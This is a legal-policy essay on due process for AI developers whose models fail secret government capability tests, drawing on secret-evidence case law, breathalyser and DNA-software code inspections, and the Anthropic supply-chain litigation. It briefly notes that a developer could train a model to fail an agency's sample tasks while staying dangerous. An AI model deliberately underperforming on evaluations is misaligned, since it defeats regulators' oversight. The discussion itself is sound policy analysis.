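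Officials also use judgement when they set physical standards, such as how much explosive a machine must find, but they have evidence to guide them. Before setting its 1993 criteria for larger baggage scanners, the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the amounts and types of explosives used in actual and attempted attacks on aircraft. An agency choosing between a 60% and a 70% threshold on a cyberattack test has no comparable record of what models with each score have enabled people to do.

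An AI agency would also have to adapt the sample test articles. A manufacturer that adjusts its machine to detect TSA's samples will probably make it better at detecting the same explosives in real baggage. But a developer could train its model to fail the sample tasks and leave it just as dangerous, so the agency would have to keep its practice tasks separate from the official ones.

The chemical tiers are a better guide to what might go wrong. DHS was estimating the harm from attacks that had not happened, so nobody could check its scores against actual results. Its formula could have put a plant in the same tier every time and still left out economic damage. Similarly, an AI model could score 62% on every run of an agency's test even if the test measures the wrong skill. The DHS case suggests that an agency needs outside reviewers with access to its full method, even if it tells developers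 the threshold.

Physical standards also tend to change slowly. The baggage scanner requirements that GAO discussed dated from 1998, 2005 and 2010, and a later GAO review found that new detection standards took two to seven years to reach airports. Manufacturers had time to obtain a clearance, read the criteria and redesign their machines. By contrast, AI agents can outgrow cyber tests within weeks, as Armadin's did.

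An AI agency would therefore have to revise its test more often. If it copied TSA's system of sharing secret criteria with cleared manufacturers, it would have to clear enough of a developer's engineers in advance and tell them about each change before they began training the next model.

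## What must a party be shown of the secret evidence against it?

A developer that knows the threshold before it trains a model can try to stay below it. If the model fails the test anyway, the developer has to respond to a score based on tasks it may never see. Courts have faced similar problems in cases about suspected terrorists, foreign companies and immigrants. Judges often use sealed review, in which they read the secret material but withhold it from the public and sometimes from the affected party. They may also require a gist, which is a summary detailed enough for the party to respond to, or let a security-cleared lawyer read the material. Judges in the United States, Europe and Canada agree that a government may keep some evidence secret, but they differ on whether a party is always entitled to a minimum amount of disclosure.

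### How American courts weigh fairness against secrecy

The usual American method comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case that had nothing to do with secrets. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first giving him a hearing in person. To decide whether it owed him one, the Court weighed three things:

- how much the decision matters to the person it affects
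- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest in its procedure, including the cost of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost. The Court thought that written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision, that he could get back pay if he won later, and that hearings for everyone in his position would be expensive.

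An agency could compare its test score to Eldridge's medical reports, since neither depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. But under the procedure the Court approved, the benefits agency gave people its provisional reasons and a summary of the main evidence before it stopped their payments, and their representatives could read everything it had relied on. A developer that receives only a score of 62% has much less information with which to contest the result, and audits have found serious errors in large parts of respected AI tests. An agency is also unlikely to compensate a developer for sales lost during a mistaken delay.

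The balance is most useful when a court applies it to each piece of evidence separately. The government loses almost nothing by disclosing how many attempts the model had at each task, but it might be able to show the tasks safely only to an expert with a security clearance. A court that made a single ruling on whether the developer may see "the evidence" would miss the option of partial disclosure.

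### When a label calls for a hearing

The *Mathews* balance applies only if the government has taken away a protected interest in liberty or property. Only some official labels do that. Judge Garcia (2026) explained the difference in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Hesai is a Chinese maker of laser sensors for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. In January 2024 the Secretary of Defense put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and Hesai sued. That October the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with one based on additional grounds and evidence. Hesai saw the unclassified evidence only after the new decision was final.

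The court applied the stigma-plus doctrine, under which a party must show damage to its reputation plus the loss of a legal right. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices in every liquor shop in town forbidding alcohol sales to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right other residents had. Hesai's listing damaged its reputation and automatically barred it from certain government contracts, grants and loans. The government objected that Hesai hadn't named any contract it wanted, but the court held that losing the right to be considered was enough.

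Four days earlier, Judge Garcia (2026) had also written the court's opinion in a case about the same list. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the drone maker DJI lost its due-process claim in that case. DJI had relied only on an alternative form of stigma-plus, which requires a label so damaging that it broadly shuts a company out of its trade. Hesai relied on the contracts and funding that the law denied it, and those losses are much easier to prove.

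An official announcement that a model is dangerously good at cyberattack might not trigger due process protections if nothing else followed from it, and some customers would take it as praise. The developer would have a stronger claim to a hearing if the finding automatically barred it from federal contracts. If the agency told only the developer that it needed a licence, the finding would have a legal consequence but would not publicly damage the developer's reputation, so the developer would probably have to argue that the agency was restricting its property. Keeping the result secret could therefore weaken the developer's reputational argument for seeing the evidence.

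### Evidence that is not classified

The D.C. Circuit set the basic American rule in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition organisations as a single foreign terrorist organisation. The court held that the department should have told them that it planned to designate them, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them reply, at least in writing. It did not require the department to show them the classified evidence.

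The same court extended this rule to business in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies planning wind farms in Oregon, close to airspace the US Navy used. Citing national security, President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that Ralls had a property interest because it already owned the companies, so it should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. A developer could make a similar argument about a model it has already built, although owning a model doesn't necessarily include the right to release it.

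These cases give a developer little protection if the agency classifies the whole test. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. The court let the Treasury use classified evidence but held that the department should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a security-cleared lawyer for the charity. The judges reasoned that a party that doesn't know the charge can't correct even a simple mistake. The charity still lost on this point because the court concluded that better procedure would not have changed the result.

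Some information may be too sensitive to summarize for the party or to show to a lawyer with a security clearance, and the Ninth Circuit allowed for that possibility. But it would be hard to argue that everything in an AI test is that sensitive.

The D.C. Circuit has not settled what happens when a decision depends critically on classified evidence that the party never sees. It said so in 2010, in another case brought by one of the Iranian organisations, and noted that in its earlier terrorism cases the unclassified evidence had been enough to support the designation. A secret capability test would raise this question directly, because there is no score without the test items.

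### Before or after the decision

In *Hesai*, the government argued that national security justified acting before hearing from the company, because companies with advance notice might hide their ownership or move assets into new entities. Garcia accepted that this danger could justify delay, but required the government to show that it existed for the particular company. Hesai's shares traded publicly and it had already been on the list for months, so the government couldn't explain what another warning would have helped Hesai conceal.

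Garcia contrasted this with a 1974 Supreme Court case in which officials seized a yacht without notice. With notice, its user could have sailed it away or hidden it. An AI agency might have a similar worry about an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. A developer that learned of a coming restriction could release the model that night. But the agency could prevent this with a short ban on release while the developer prepared its reply, so the risk is a poor reason to delay notice until after a final decision.

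The government also argued that Hesai should lose because it hadn't said what extra evidence it would have submitted. The court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, because Hesai had never had the chance to fit its arguments to the evidence, some of which was new. The court's reasoning applies more strongly to a developer that has never seen the test items, since it can hardly identify which of them are wrong.

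Although Hesai won, the court sent the case back so that the Secretary could hear the company, and left the designation in force in the meantime, as it had done for the Iranian organisations. If a court treated a failed capability test the same way, a developer could win its case and still be unable to release the model until the agency had reconsidered, and a year's delay may do an AI company as much damage as losing.

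### Anthropic's two lawsuits

A dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic produced two court rulings on due process in 2026, though neither case involved a capability test. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk". Hegseth then sent formal designations under two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

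The California case ended with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Using the *Mathews* balance, she also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process.

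The government based its entire case for the designation on a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only through the lawsuit. It then submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

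Lin concluded that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if the department had raised it beforehand. The department had plenty of opportunity to do so, since Michael was still emailing the company's chief executive about contract terms on 4 March. Anthropic knew that officials disliked those terms, but until it sued, it did not know they also thought the company could switch the model off.

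The government defended its decision in court by raising a different concern, that a future version of Claude might contain hidden weaknesses. Lin replied that the department controls when it installs a new version, so no emergency justified skipping a hearing. The government also did not show that a need for secrecy had kept it from giving notice, and it had filed all the documents behind the decision on the court's public docket.

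The California ruling is therefore good evidence that officials can misunderstand an AI system in ways its developer could easily correct. It is much weaker evidence about a developer's right to see secret test items, because the government had no secrets to protect. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already found a likely due-process violation on similar grounds in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

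The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for two of the three judges, rejected the due-process claim. In his view, the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, and had given it an opportunity to contest them. That opportunity came after the decision, and the reasons may not have come promptly. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the company received the notice on 4 March but not the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

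The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Hegseth had also found under that law that an urgent national security interest required immediate action.

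The courts also disagreed about how much the technical misunderstanding mattered. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might supply updates. It also cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users. If those reasons were sufficient, correcting the misunderstanding might not have changed the decision.

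The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's claim that the majority called the missing procedure harmless because a hearing beforehand "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". If that account is accurate, the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which different judges of the same court refused to make such an assumption five weeks earlier. The formal finding of urgency in Anthropic's case may distinguish it from *Hesai*. The months of negotiation may also do so, though they were about contract terms, not about switching off the model.

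Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, mainly because she thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports a permanent injunction in California and no further action there.

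A numerical threshold would make it easier to judge whether a mistake mattered. Under the 60% rule, a developer that found three wrong marks instead of four would still be over the limit, at 60.5%. A supply-chain decision, by contrast, can rest on several vague reasons, and nobody can be sure whether it would stand without one of them.

### A minimum that secrecy cannot remove

European judges have been more willing to require governments to give the affected party some information, whatever the reasons for secrecy. The leading case is *A v United Kingdom* (2009), from the European Court of Human Rights. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, partly on evidence they could not see. The Court held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the lawyer who represents him in closed hearings.

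The Court gave the example of an allegation that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi or an innocent reason for being there even if the government kept its informants secret. A general allegation that he belonged to a terrorist network would give him nothing specific to rebut. Some detainees knew that the government suspected them of raising money for terrorism and had seen evidence of the money, but not the secret evidence connecting it to terrorism. The Court found this unfair too.

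Britain's highest court applied the ruling a few months later in *AF (No 3)* (2009). The case concerned control orders, which could confine a suspect to his home for much of the day. The government argued in effect that secrecy was fair if disclosure would have made no difference, and the judges rejected this. Lord Phillips said that suspicion can come from misreading facts that the suspect could explain. Lord Hoffmann thought the Strasbourg court was wrong but felt bound to follow it.

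The minimum does not apply to every dispute. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. He claimed his employer had discriminated against him over his race and religion. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence, since his civil claim didn't threaten his liberty. Lord Kerr disagreed because he thought a party can't have a fair hearing without knowing what it has to answer.

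In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the British Treasury had shut out of the UK financial market, was entitled to a gist. The Treasury's order threatened a large part of the bank's business. A company that fails an AI test might seem closer to Tariq than to a prisoner, but it could make an argument similar to the bank's if it can't sell its most valuable product. It probably couldn't if it faced only a week's delay.

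In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making an order against it, and that singling out the bank was irrational and disproportionate. At the government's request, the Court had held a short closed hearing to consider a secret part of the lower court's judgment. Lord Neuberger wrote that the secret material had made no difference, and that courts should be reluctant to go into closed session again. A government's claim that judges need to see secret material may therefore deserve some scepticism, even when the judges can't assess that claim without looking at the material.

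In *ZZ* (C-300/11), the European Union's highest court ruled in 2013 on the case of a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds. The Court held that Britain always had to tell him the essence of the grounds for the decision, but could sometimes withhold the evidence behind them. For an AI test, the grounds would include how the model exceeded the limit and at what kinds of task, and the evidence would include the tasks themselves. This distinction works less well for a test than for an allegation about a man's conduct, because a developer can't recall what happened during the test and give its own account.

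Canada reached a similar position in two steps. *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007) concerned a system for detaining and deporting foreigners as security risks. A judge examined the secret evidence, but nobody argued for the detainee in the closed hearings. The Supreme Court of Canada found this unconstitutional because even a careful judge can't make up for the absence of someone who knows the detainee's side. Parliament then added special advocates, and the Court upheld the revised system in *Harkat* (2014). It interpreted the law to guarantee an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure. If the government won't disclose that much, it must withdraw the evidence.

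### How special advocates work

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who argues for a party that can't see the secret evidence. Britain introduced the role in 1997, after the Strasbourg court had criticised the way it handled security cases in deportation. A typical case goes as follows:

1. The government separates its evidence into open and closed material. The party and its ordinary lawyers see only the open material.
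2. The special advocate reads the open material and discusses the case with them.
3. The special advocate reads the closed material, and from then on may not discuss the case with the party without permission.
4. In closed hearings, the special advocate asks the judge to move more evidence into the open, questions the government's witnesses and argues against its conclusions.

The main complaint is about the ban on communication. An advocate who sees a secret photograph of a meeting can't ask the man in it why he was there. British special advocates have told Parliament that they rarely ask for permission to communicate, partly because the government would see the request and learn what they were thinking. They have also complained that they have no practical way to get independent expert help. In *Harkat*, the Canadian court told judges to be generous in allowing communication if it wouldn't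 reveal the secrets.

Both complaints would be serious in a dispute over an AI test. A lawyer could read 200 cyberattack tasks without noticing that four answers were wrong, so the special advocate would need an expert. The expert might see from a transcript that the model "solved" a task by using a password left on the practice server by mistake. The expert would then want to ask the developer how the model usually behaves when it finds a password, to learn whether this was a fluke. A judge could approve such questions beforehand, since they reveal very little about the task.

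The cleared lawyer in *Al Haramain*, by contrast, works for the party and owes it the usual professional loyalty, but can't tell it what the classified documents contain. The party is likely to trust its own lawyer more, but an agency might trust this lawyer less, particularly if the same law firm advised the developer on how to train its next model.

### Substitutes for secret evidence in American trials

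American criminal courts have a more exact way to replace secret evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides which classified information matters to the defence. The government can then ask to black out certain details, supply a summary, or admit a fact that the information would tend to prove. For example, if a secret report would show that a defendant was in Paris on 4 May, the government could admit that he was there without revealing to the jury who had watched him.

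When the defence wants to use classified information at trial, the judge may accept a substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the substitute doesn't meet that standard and the government still refuses disclosure, the judge can exclude a witness, decide an issue against the government or dismiss the charges.

The Act covers only criminal cases, so it wouldn't apply to a licensing decision, but its standard would suit one. An agency that had marked 28 faulty tasks in a model's favour could admit this without revealing the tasks, and the developer could then recalculate the model's score. But the agency could admit only the faults it knew about, so an admission is a poor substitute for the test items if nobody on the other side has had a chance to find mistakes in them.

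### What a gist of a failing score would contain

The training-camp example suggests that a gist has to be specific enough for a developer to check each statement against something it knows, or offer another explanation. The table gives invented statements for the same 200-task test.

| Too general to answer | Specific enough to answer |
|---|---|
| The model exceeded the permitted score. | The model completed 124 of 200 tasks, and the limit is 120. |
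| The agency tested the developer's new model. | The agency tested the version that it received on 3 May, with the outer safeguards switched off. |
| The model had suitable tools. | The model had a web browser and a code editor, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. |
| The agency checked the marking. | A program marked every task, and a specialist checked 20 of the 124 passes. |
| The model could help with serious attacks. | The model took control of practice web servers without human help. |

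A developer could answer several of the specific statements without seeing any of the tasks. It might reply that the 3 May version was an early one it never meant to release, or that ten attempts was more than the published method allowed. It could also ask for a specialist to check the other 104 passes.

The gist should also break the score down by task type. Suppose the test has four groups of 50 tasks, and the developer has built a practice test with the same structure from the published description.

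| Group of tasks | Official test (of 50) | Practice test (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | 33 | 32 |
| Writing attacks for known flaws | 24 | 25 |
| Moving through a practice network | 20 | 21 |
| Breaking into web servers | 47 | 30 |
| Total | 124 of 200 (62%) | 108 of 200 (54%) |

The developer would learn little from the totals alone. If the two tests were equally hard, a gap of eight points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. The developer would learn much more from the breakdown, because three groups differ by a single mark and the web-server group differs by 17. A gap that large would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand tests.

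The web-server tasks may be easier than the developer expected, the marking program may be too lax, or the tasks may have leaked into the training data. The developer can't tell which from the gist, but it can ask a cleared reviewer to start with those 47 marks. Four mistakes among them would be enough to change the outcome. The breakdown would be of little use to an attacker and wouldn't help the developer train its next model to fail particular tasks.

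The agency shouldn't be the only judge of whether its gist is adequate. In the California case, the department didn't realise it had made a mistake, so it could not have known which detail of its reasoning Anthropic would correct. A judge or special advocate should compare the gist with the full record and ask what an engineer would want to know. They should also check that the gist doesn't leave out a fact that helps the developer, such as a second run in which the model scored 59%.

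An agency may insist that even a breakdown by group is too sensitive to disclose. Under the approach in *Harkat*, it would then have to stop relying on the score. It could retest the model with tasks it is willing to describe, or base its decision on other evidence that the developer can answer.

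## How have courts treated tests and scoring methods kept as trade secrets?

A developer may learn from a gist that its model did suspiciously well on the web-server tasks, but someone still has to read those tasks to find any mistakes. When a private company owned the secret test or scoring method, American courts have often let an outside expert examine it under a duty of confidentiality.

### An aptitude test that a leak would have spoiled

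In 1971 the Detroit Edison Company, a Michigan electric utility, invited staff to apply for six jobs maintaining instruments at its Monroe power station. Ten people from the plant applied, but none reached 10.3, the minimum score on the company's aptitude tests. Their union complained that the company had unfairly passed over senior workers, and asked for the test questions, the answer sheets and each applicant's score.

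The company gave the union its validation studies, which compared employees' scores with supervisors' ratings. It also supplied the applicants' scores without names, and its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the union had received about 146 sample questions similar to the real ones. The company would not give the union the real questions but offered to show them to an industrial psychologist of the union's choice. The union replied that it shouldn't have to hire an outsider for routine work.

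The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to give everything directly to the union. The union could not copy the tests or show them to employees who might take them, and had to return them afterwards.

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this order. The tests measured aptitude only if applicants had not prepared for them, and after a leak, a high score might have shown only that someone had memorised the answers. The majority doubted that a court could punish the union for breaking the Board's conditions, and thought accidental leaks were the more realistic danger anyway. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce the order for direct delivery.

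This case helps an agency that offers its test items to a developer's expert, but gives little support to one that shows them to nobody. The company had not argued before the Board that the questions were irrelevant, so the Court didn't decide whether the company could have withheld them altogether. The union's claim also came from a labour statute, not from the constitutional right to due process.

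The union's side won partial relief without seeing the test questions. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, an arbitrator used the company's validation statistics to conclude that the 10.3 threshold was too high, because it excluded some people who would probably succeed in the job. He ordered the company to consider the other qualifications of three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and one of them was promoted. A developer could challenge a 60% threshold in a similar way if the agency disclosed the study behind it. But the company's statistics could not have revealed a wrong answer to a particular question.

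### Scores that nobody could check

Unlike Detroit Edison, which held the tests it was defending, the Houston school district in Texas used scores it couldn't check. Between 2011 and 2015, it rated many teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district.

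The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It generally put teachers scoring below −2 in the lowest category, although the teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due-process claim go forward. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Because the method compared teachers with each other, an error in one score could change everyone else's. The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, partly because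 it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district.

Smith relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for using cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not get a retest. A federal appeals court found this unfair even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger argument in one respect, because a drug test looks for a physical substance by a widely accepted method, while "effectiveness" is intangible and experts disagree about how to measure it. Skill at cyberattack is more like effectiveness than like a physical substance in a urine sample.

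The district objected that due process didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the proper remedy would then be to overturn the district's policy. An AI agency that bought a secret test from a private company could face the same choice between letting the developer check the score and no longer using it.

Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that the system was too vague. They knew that a low score could cost them their jobs, and the district had explained in general terms how the system worked. His two rulings are consistent with a distinction between being unable to know a rule and being unable to contest a finding.

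The parties settled before trial (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district promised not to use these scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The case therefore produced no final judgment on due process and did not establish that SAS's code contained errors.

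Wisconsin's highest court was more tolerant of a secret method in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned a computerised risk score used in sentencing. By Smith's summary, using the proprietary tool did not violate due process when the score did not determine the sentence. The Houston district also argued that its score was only one factor, but Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would ignore a score the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. Under the invented 60% statute, the score alone determines whether a developer needs a licence, so *Loomis* would be a weak precedent for the agency.

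People can sometimes find faults in a scoring system without seeing its code. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the news organisation ProPublica examined a widely used algorithm for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. That kind of check requires a record of what people later did. A test for catastrophic attacks has no such record, so critics of the test depend more on seeing the test itself.

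### What inspectors found in a breath-testing machine

New Jersey's drink-driving law works much like a capability threshold. A driver whose blood contains at least 0.08% alcohol is guilty without further proof of impairment. Police measured this with the Alcotest, which estimates blood alcohol from a breath sample. Twenty defendants challenged the device, and its manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code.

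Michael Patrick King, the judge whom the New Jersey Supreme Court had appointed to investigate, decided that he could count Draeger's refusal as evidence against the machine. After four months of hearings, he still found the machine generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in *State v. Chun* (2007) the court gave the defendants a chance to have the code analysed at their own expense. The court wanted an independent software company to analyse it so that Draeger's secrets would stay protected. When the two sides could not agree on a company, the court let each side hire its own.

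The two companies reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) confirmed that the inspection had found a real fault. If a driver's first two breath samples differed too much, the machine took a third, and a programming error could then make the final result wrong. The printout still recorded each measurement correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate these results. It also ordered the state to re-enable a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court allowed the results as evidence, subject to these and other conditions.

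An AI agency could correct mistakes in the same way if it kept the outcome and transcript of every task and not just the 62%. Without those records, it might have to test the model again, perhaps after the developer had changed it.

The defendants later complained that the state had not made the software changes the court had ordered. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court rejected this challenge and again found the test reliable. Inspection may therefore expose an error without ensuring that anyone fixes it promptly.

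Reading the Alcotest's code would not have caught a later problem. The New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Appoints Special Master to Manage Cases in Alcotest Decision* (2019) describes more than 20,600 decided cases that relied on machines not calibrated with the proper thermometer. The state's Supreme Court had ruled that results from those machines were not reliable evidence. An expert checking an AI test would likewise need records of its settings as well as the test items.

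### How a protective order works

A protective order is a court order that lets named people see confidential material for a case and forbids them to use or share it for any other purpose. A New Jersey murder case shows why the terms of such an order matter. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, the company Cybergenetics used its TrueAllele software to link Corey Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. The samples contained too little DNA, or too complex a mixture, for traditional analysis, so the software estimated how strongly the evidence pointed to him.

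Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to inspect the source code before the trial judge decided whether the software was reliable enough to use. Cybergenetics offered access on strict terms, and the defence proposed looser ones.

| Condition | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | An expert with no stake in a competing product | Experts with no stake in competing software, and others who agree to the order |
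| Where | A place the company chose, under supervision and video recording | A stand-alone computer that the company provided |
| Notes and tools | Handwritten notes only, which the expert had to give to the company | Notes, necessary software and screenshots of relevant code |
| Court documents | Not specified | Filed under seal, so that the public can't read them |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million fine and other liability | Civil and criminal penalties |

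The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, said he could not inspect the code rigorously without running it. He also needed to consult biologists and statisticians, which Cybergenetics's ban on email would make harder. He doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach. The company agreed to let him keep the notes but left most of its other terms in place.

The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and ordered access under an appropriate protective order. A defendant must show a specific need for such access. The trial judge should consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how precise the request is, and how to protect the company's secrets. Criminal Legal News reports that the appeals court wanted the protective order to have "teeth", such as suspending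 a lawyer's licence or prosecuting someone for contempt of court.

The state had argued that validation studies showed that TrueAllele worked, but the court wasn't satisfied because no outsider had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. It pointed to a rival program from New York City's medical examiner, which the city had used in thousands of cases. Adams had found that the program's code did not match the methods in its validation studies. The court also said that inspectors had found errors in another rival, STRmix, but STRmix (2021) disputed some claims that groups supporting Pickett had made to the court about its software. The court ruled before any outsider had inspected TrueAllele, so the ruling isn't evidence that TrueAllele itself had faults.

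A court could adapt the defence's terms for the 200-task AI test. It could have the tasks, the answer key, the marking program and the model's transcripts put on an offline computer in a room the agency controls. The developer's expert could run the marking program there but not take copies away. Cybergenetics excluded competitors' experts because it was worried about competitors, but an agency would worry more about developers gaming the test. The court's order should therefore bar the expert from helping to train the developer's models until the agency retires the tasks.

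The developer could also show the specific need that New Jersey requires by pointing to a result such as the 47 web-server passes, compared with 30 on its own practice test. It could ask to see the web-server tasks first, which would expose fewer of the agency's secrets than asking for the whole test.

### Who can afford an expert

Protective orders favour parties that can pay for experts. Justice Byron White raised this problem in his *Detroit Edison* dissent, writing that the cost of a psychologist might discourage the union from asking for useful information, and that a psychologist might prove unnecessary. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics' founder estimated that someone reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. He was arguing against disclosure, but a defendant without much money might also conclude that reviewing the code is impractical.

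One reply is that a party given the material directly would still need an expert. The administrative judge who first heard the Detroit Edison dispute thought only professionals could analyse the tests properly. This seems even more true of cyberattack tasks, and a developer whose own specialists train its models would have to bring in an outside expert anyway.

Inspection can also help people who didn't pay for it. The two software companies in the Alcotest case examined one machine, and the court applied the results to drink-driving prosecutions across New Jersey. The court also required Draeger to offer training to defence lawyers and their experts at a reasonable cost. If one developer's expert found 30 faulty tasks in an AI test, the agency could correct the scores of every model tested on it.

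This is only a partial answer, because someone has to pay for the first inspection. If two experts each spent an hour on each of the 200 tasks and charged $300 an hour, the inspection would cost $120,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but a small research group might not be able to. A legislature could require the agency to pay for an independent reviewer when a small developer shows good reason to doubt its score. Otherwise, the right to contest a score would be worth much more to the largest companies than to small developers.

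### When the developer has secrets too

Testing can also expose the developer's secrets, since an agency may receive an unreleased model and transcripts of its hidden reasoning. Musser explains that AI companies rely heavily on trade-secret law because copyright and patents often don't protect model weights. A competitor that sees enough of a model's inputs and outputs can train a cheaper imitation, so an agency that published full test transcripts to justify its decision might give competitors some of the developer's work.

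The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause. Pesticide companies had to give the EPA confidential data to register their products. Musser explains that, for a period when the statute had promised secrecy, the EPA could not use one company's data to approve competitors' products without compensating the company that supplied it. The Court accepted a system that sent payment disputes to arbitration first.

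Under *Monsanto*, a developer would have a weak claim if an agency merely tested its model in confidence, because its trade secrets would keep their commercial value. The claim would be much stronger if the agency promised confidentiality and then published details of how the developer had trained the model.

Courts have rarely struck down disclosure laws for taking trade secrets without compensation. Musser found only one case in which a court invalidated an entire statute on this ground. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* concerned a Massachusetts law that would have exposed tobacco companies' formulas. One judge in the majority thought that publication would destroy the property completely and would therefore automatically be a taking. The other applied a broader test that weighs the economic harm, the nature of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations.

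Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013. In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that the law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI said that its choice of datasets gave it a competitive advantage and that it had reasonably expected the law to protect that secret. Hattingh was sceptical because a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

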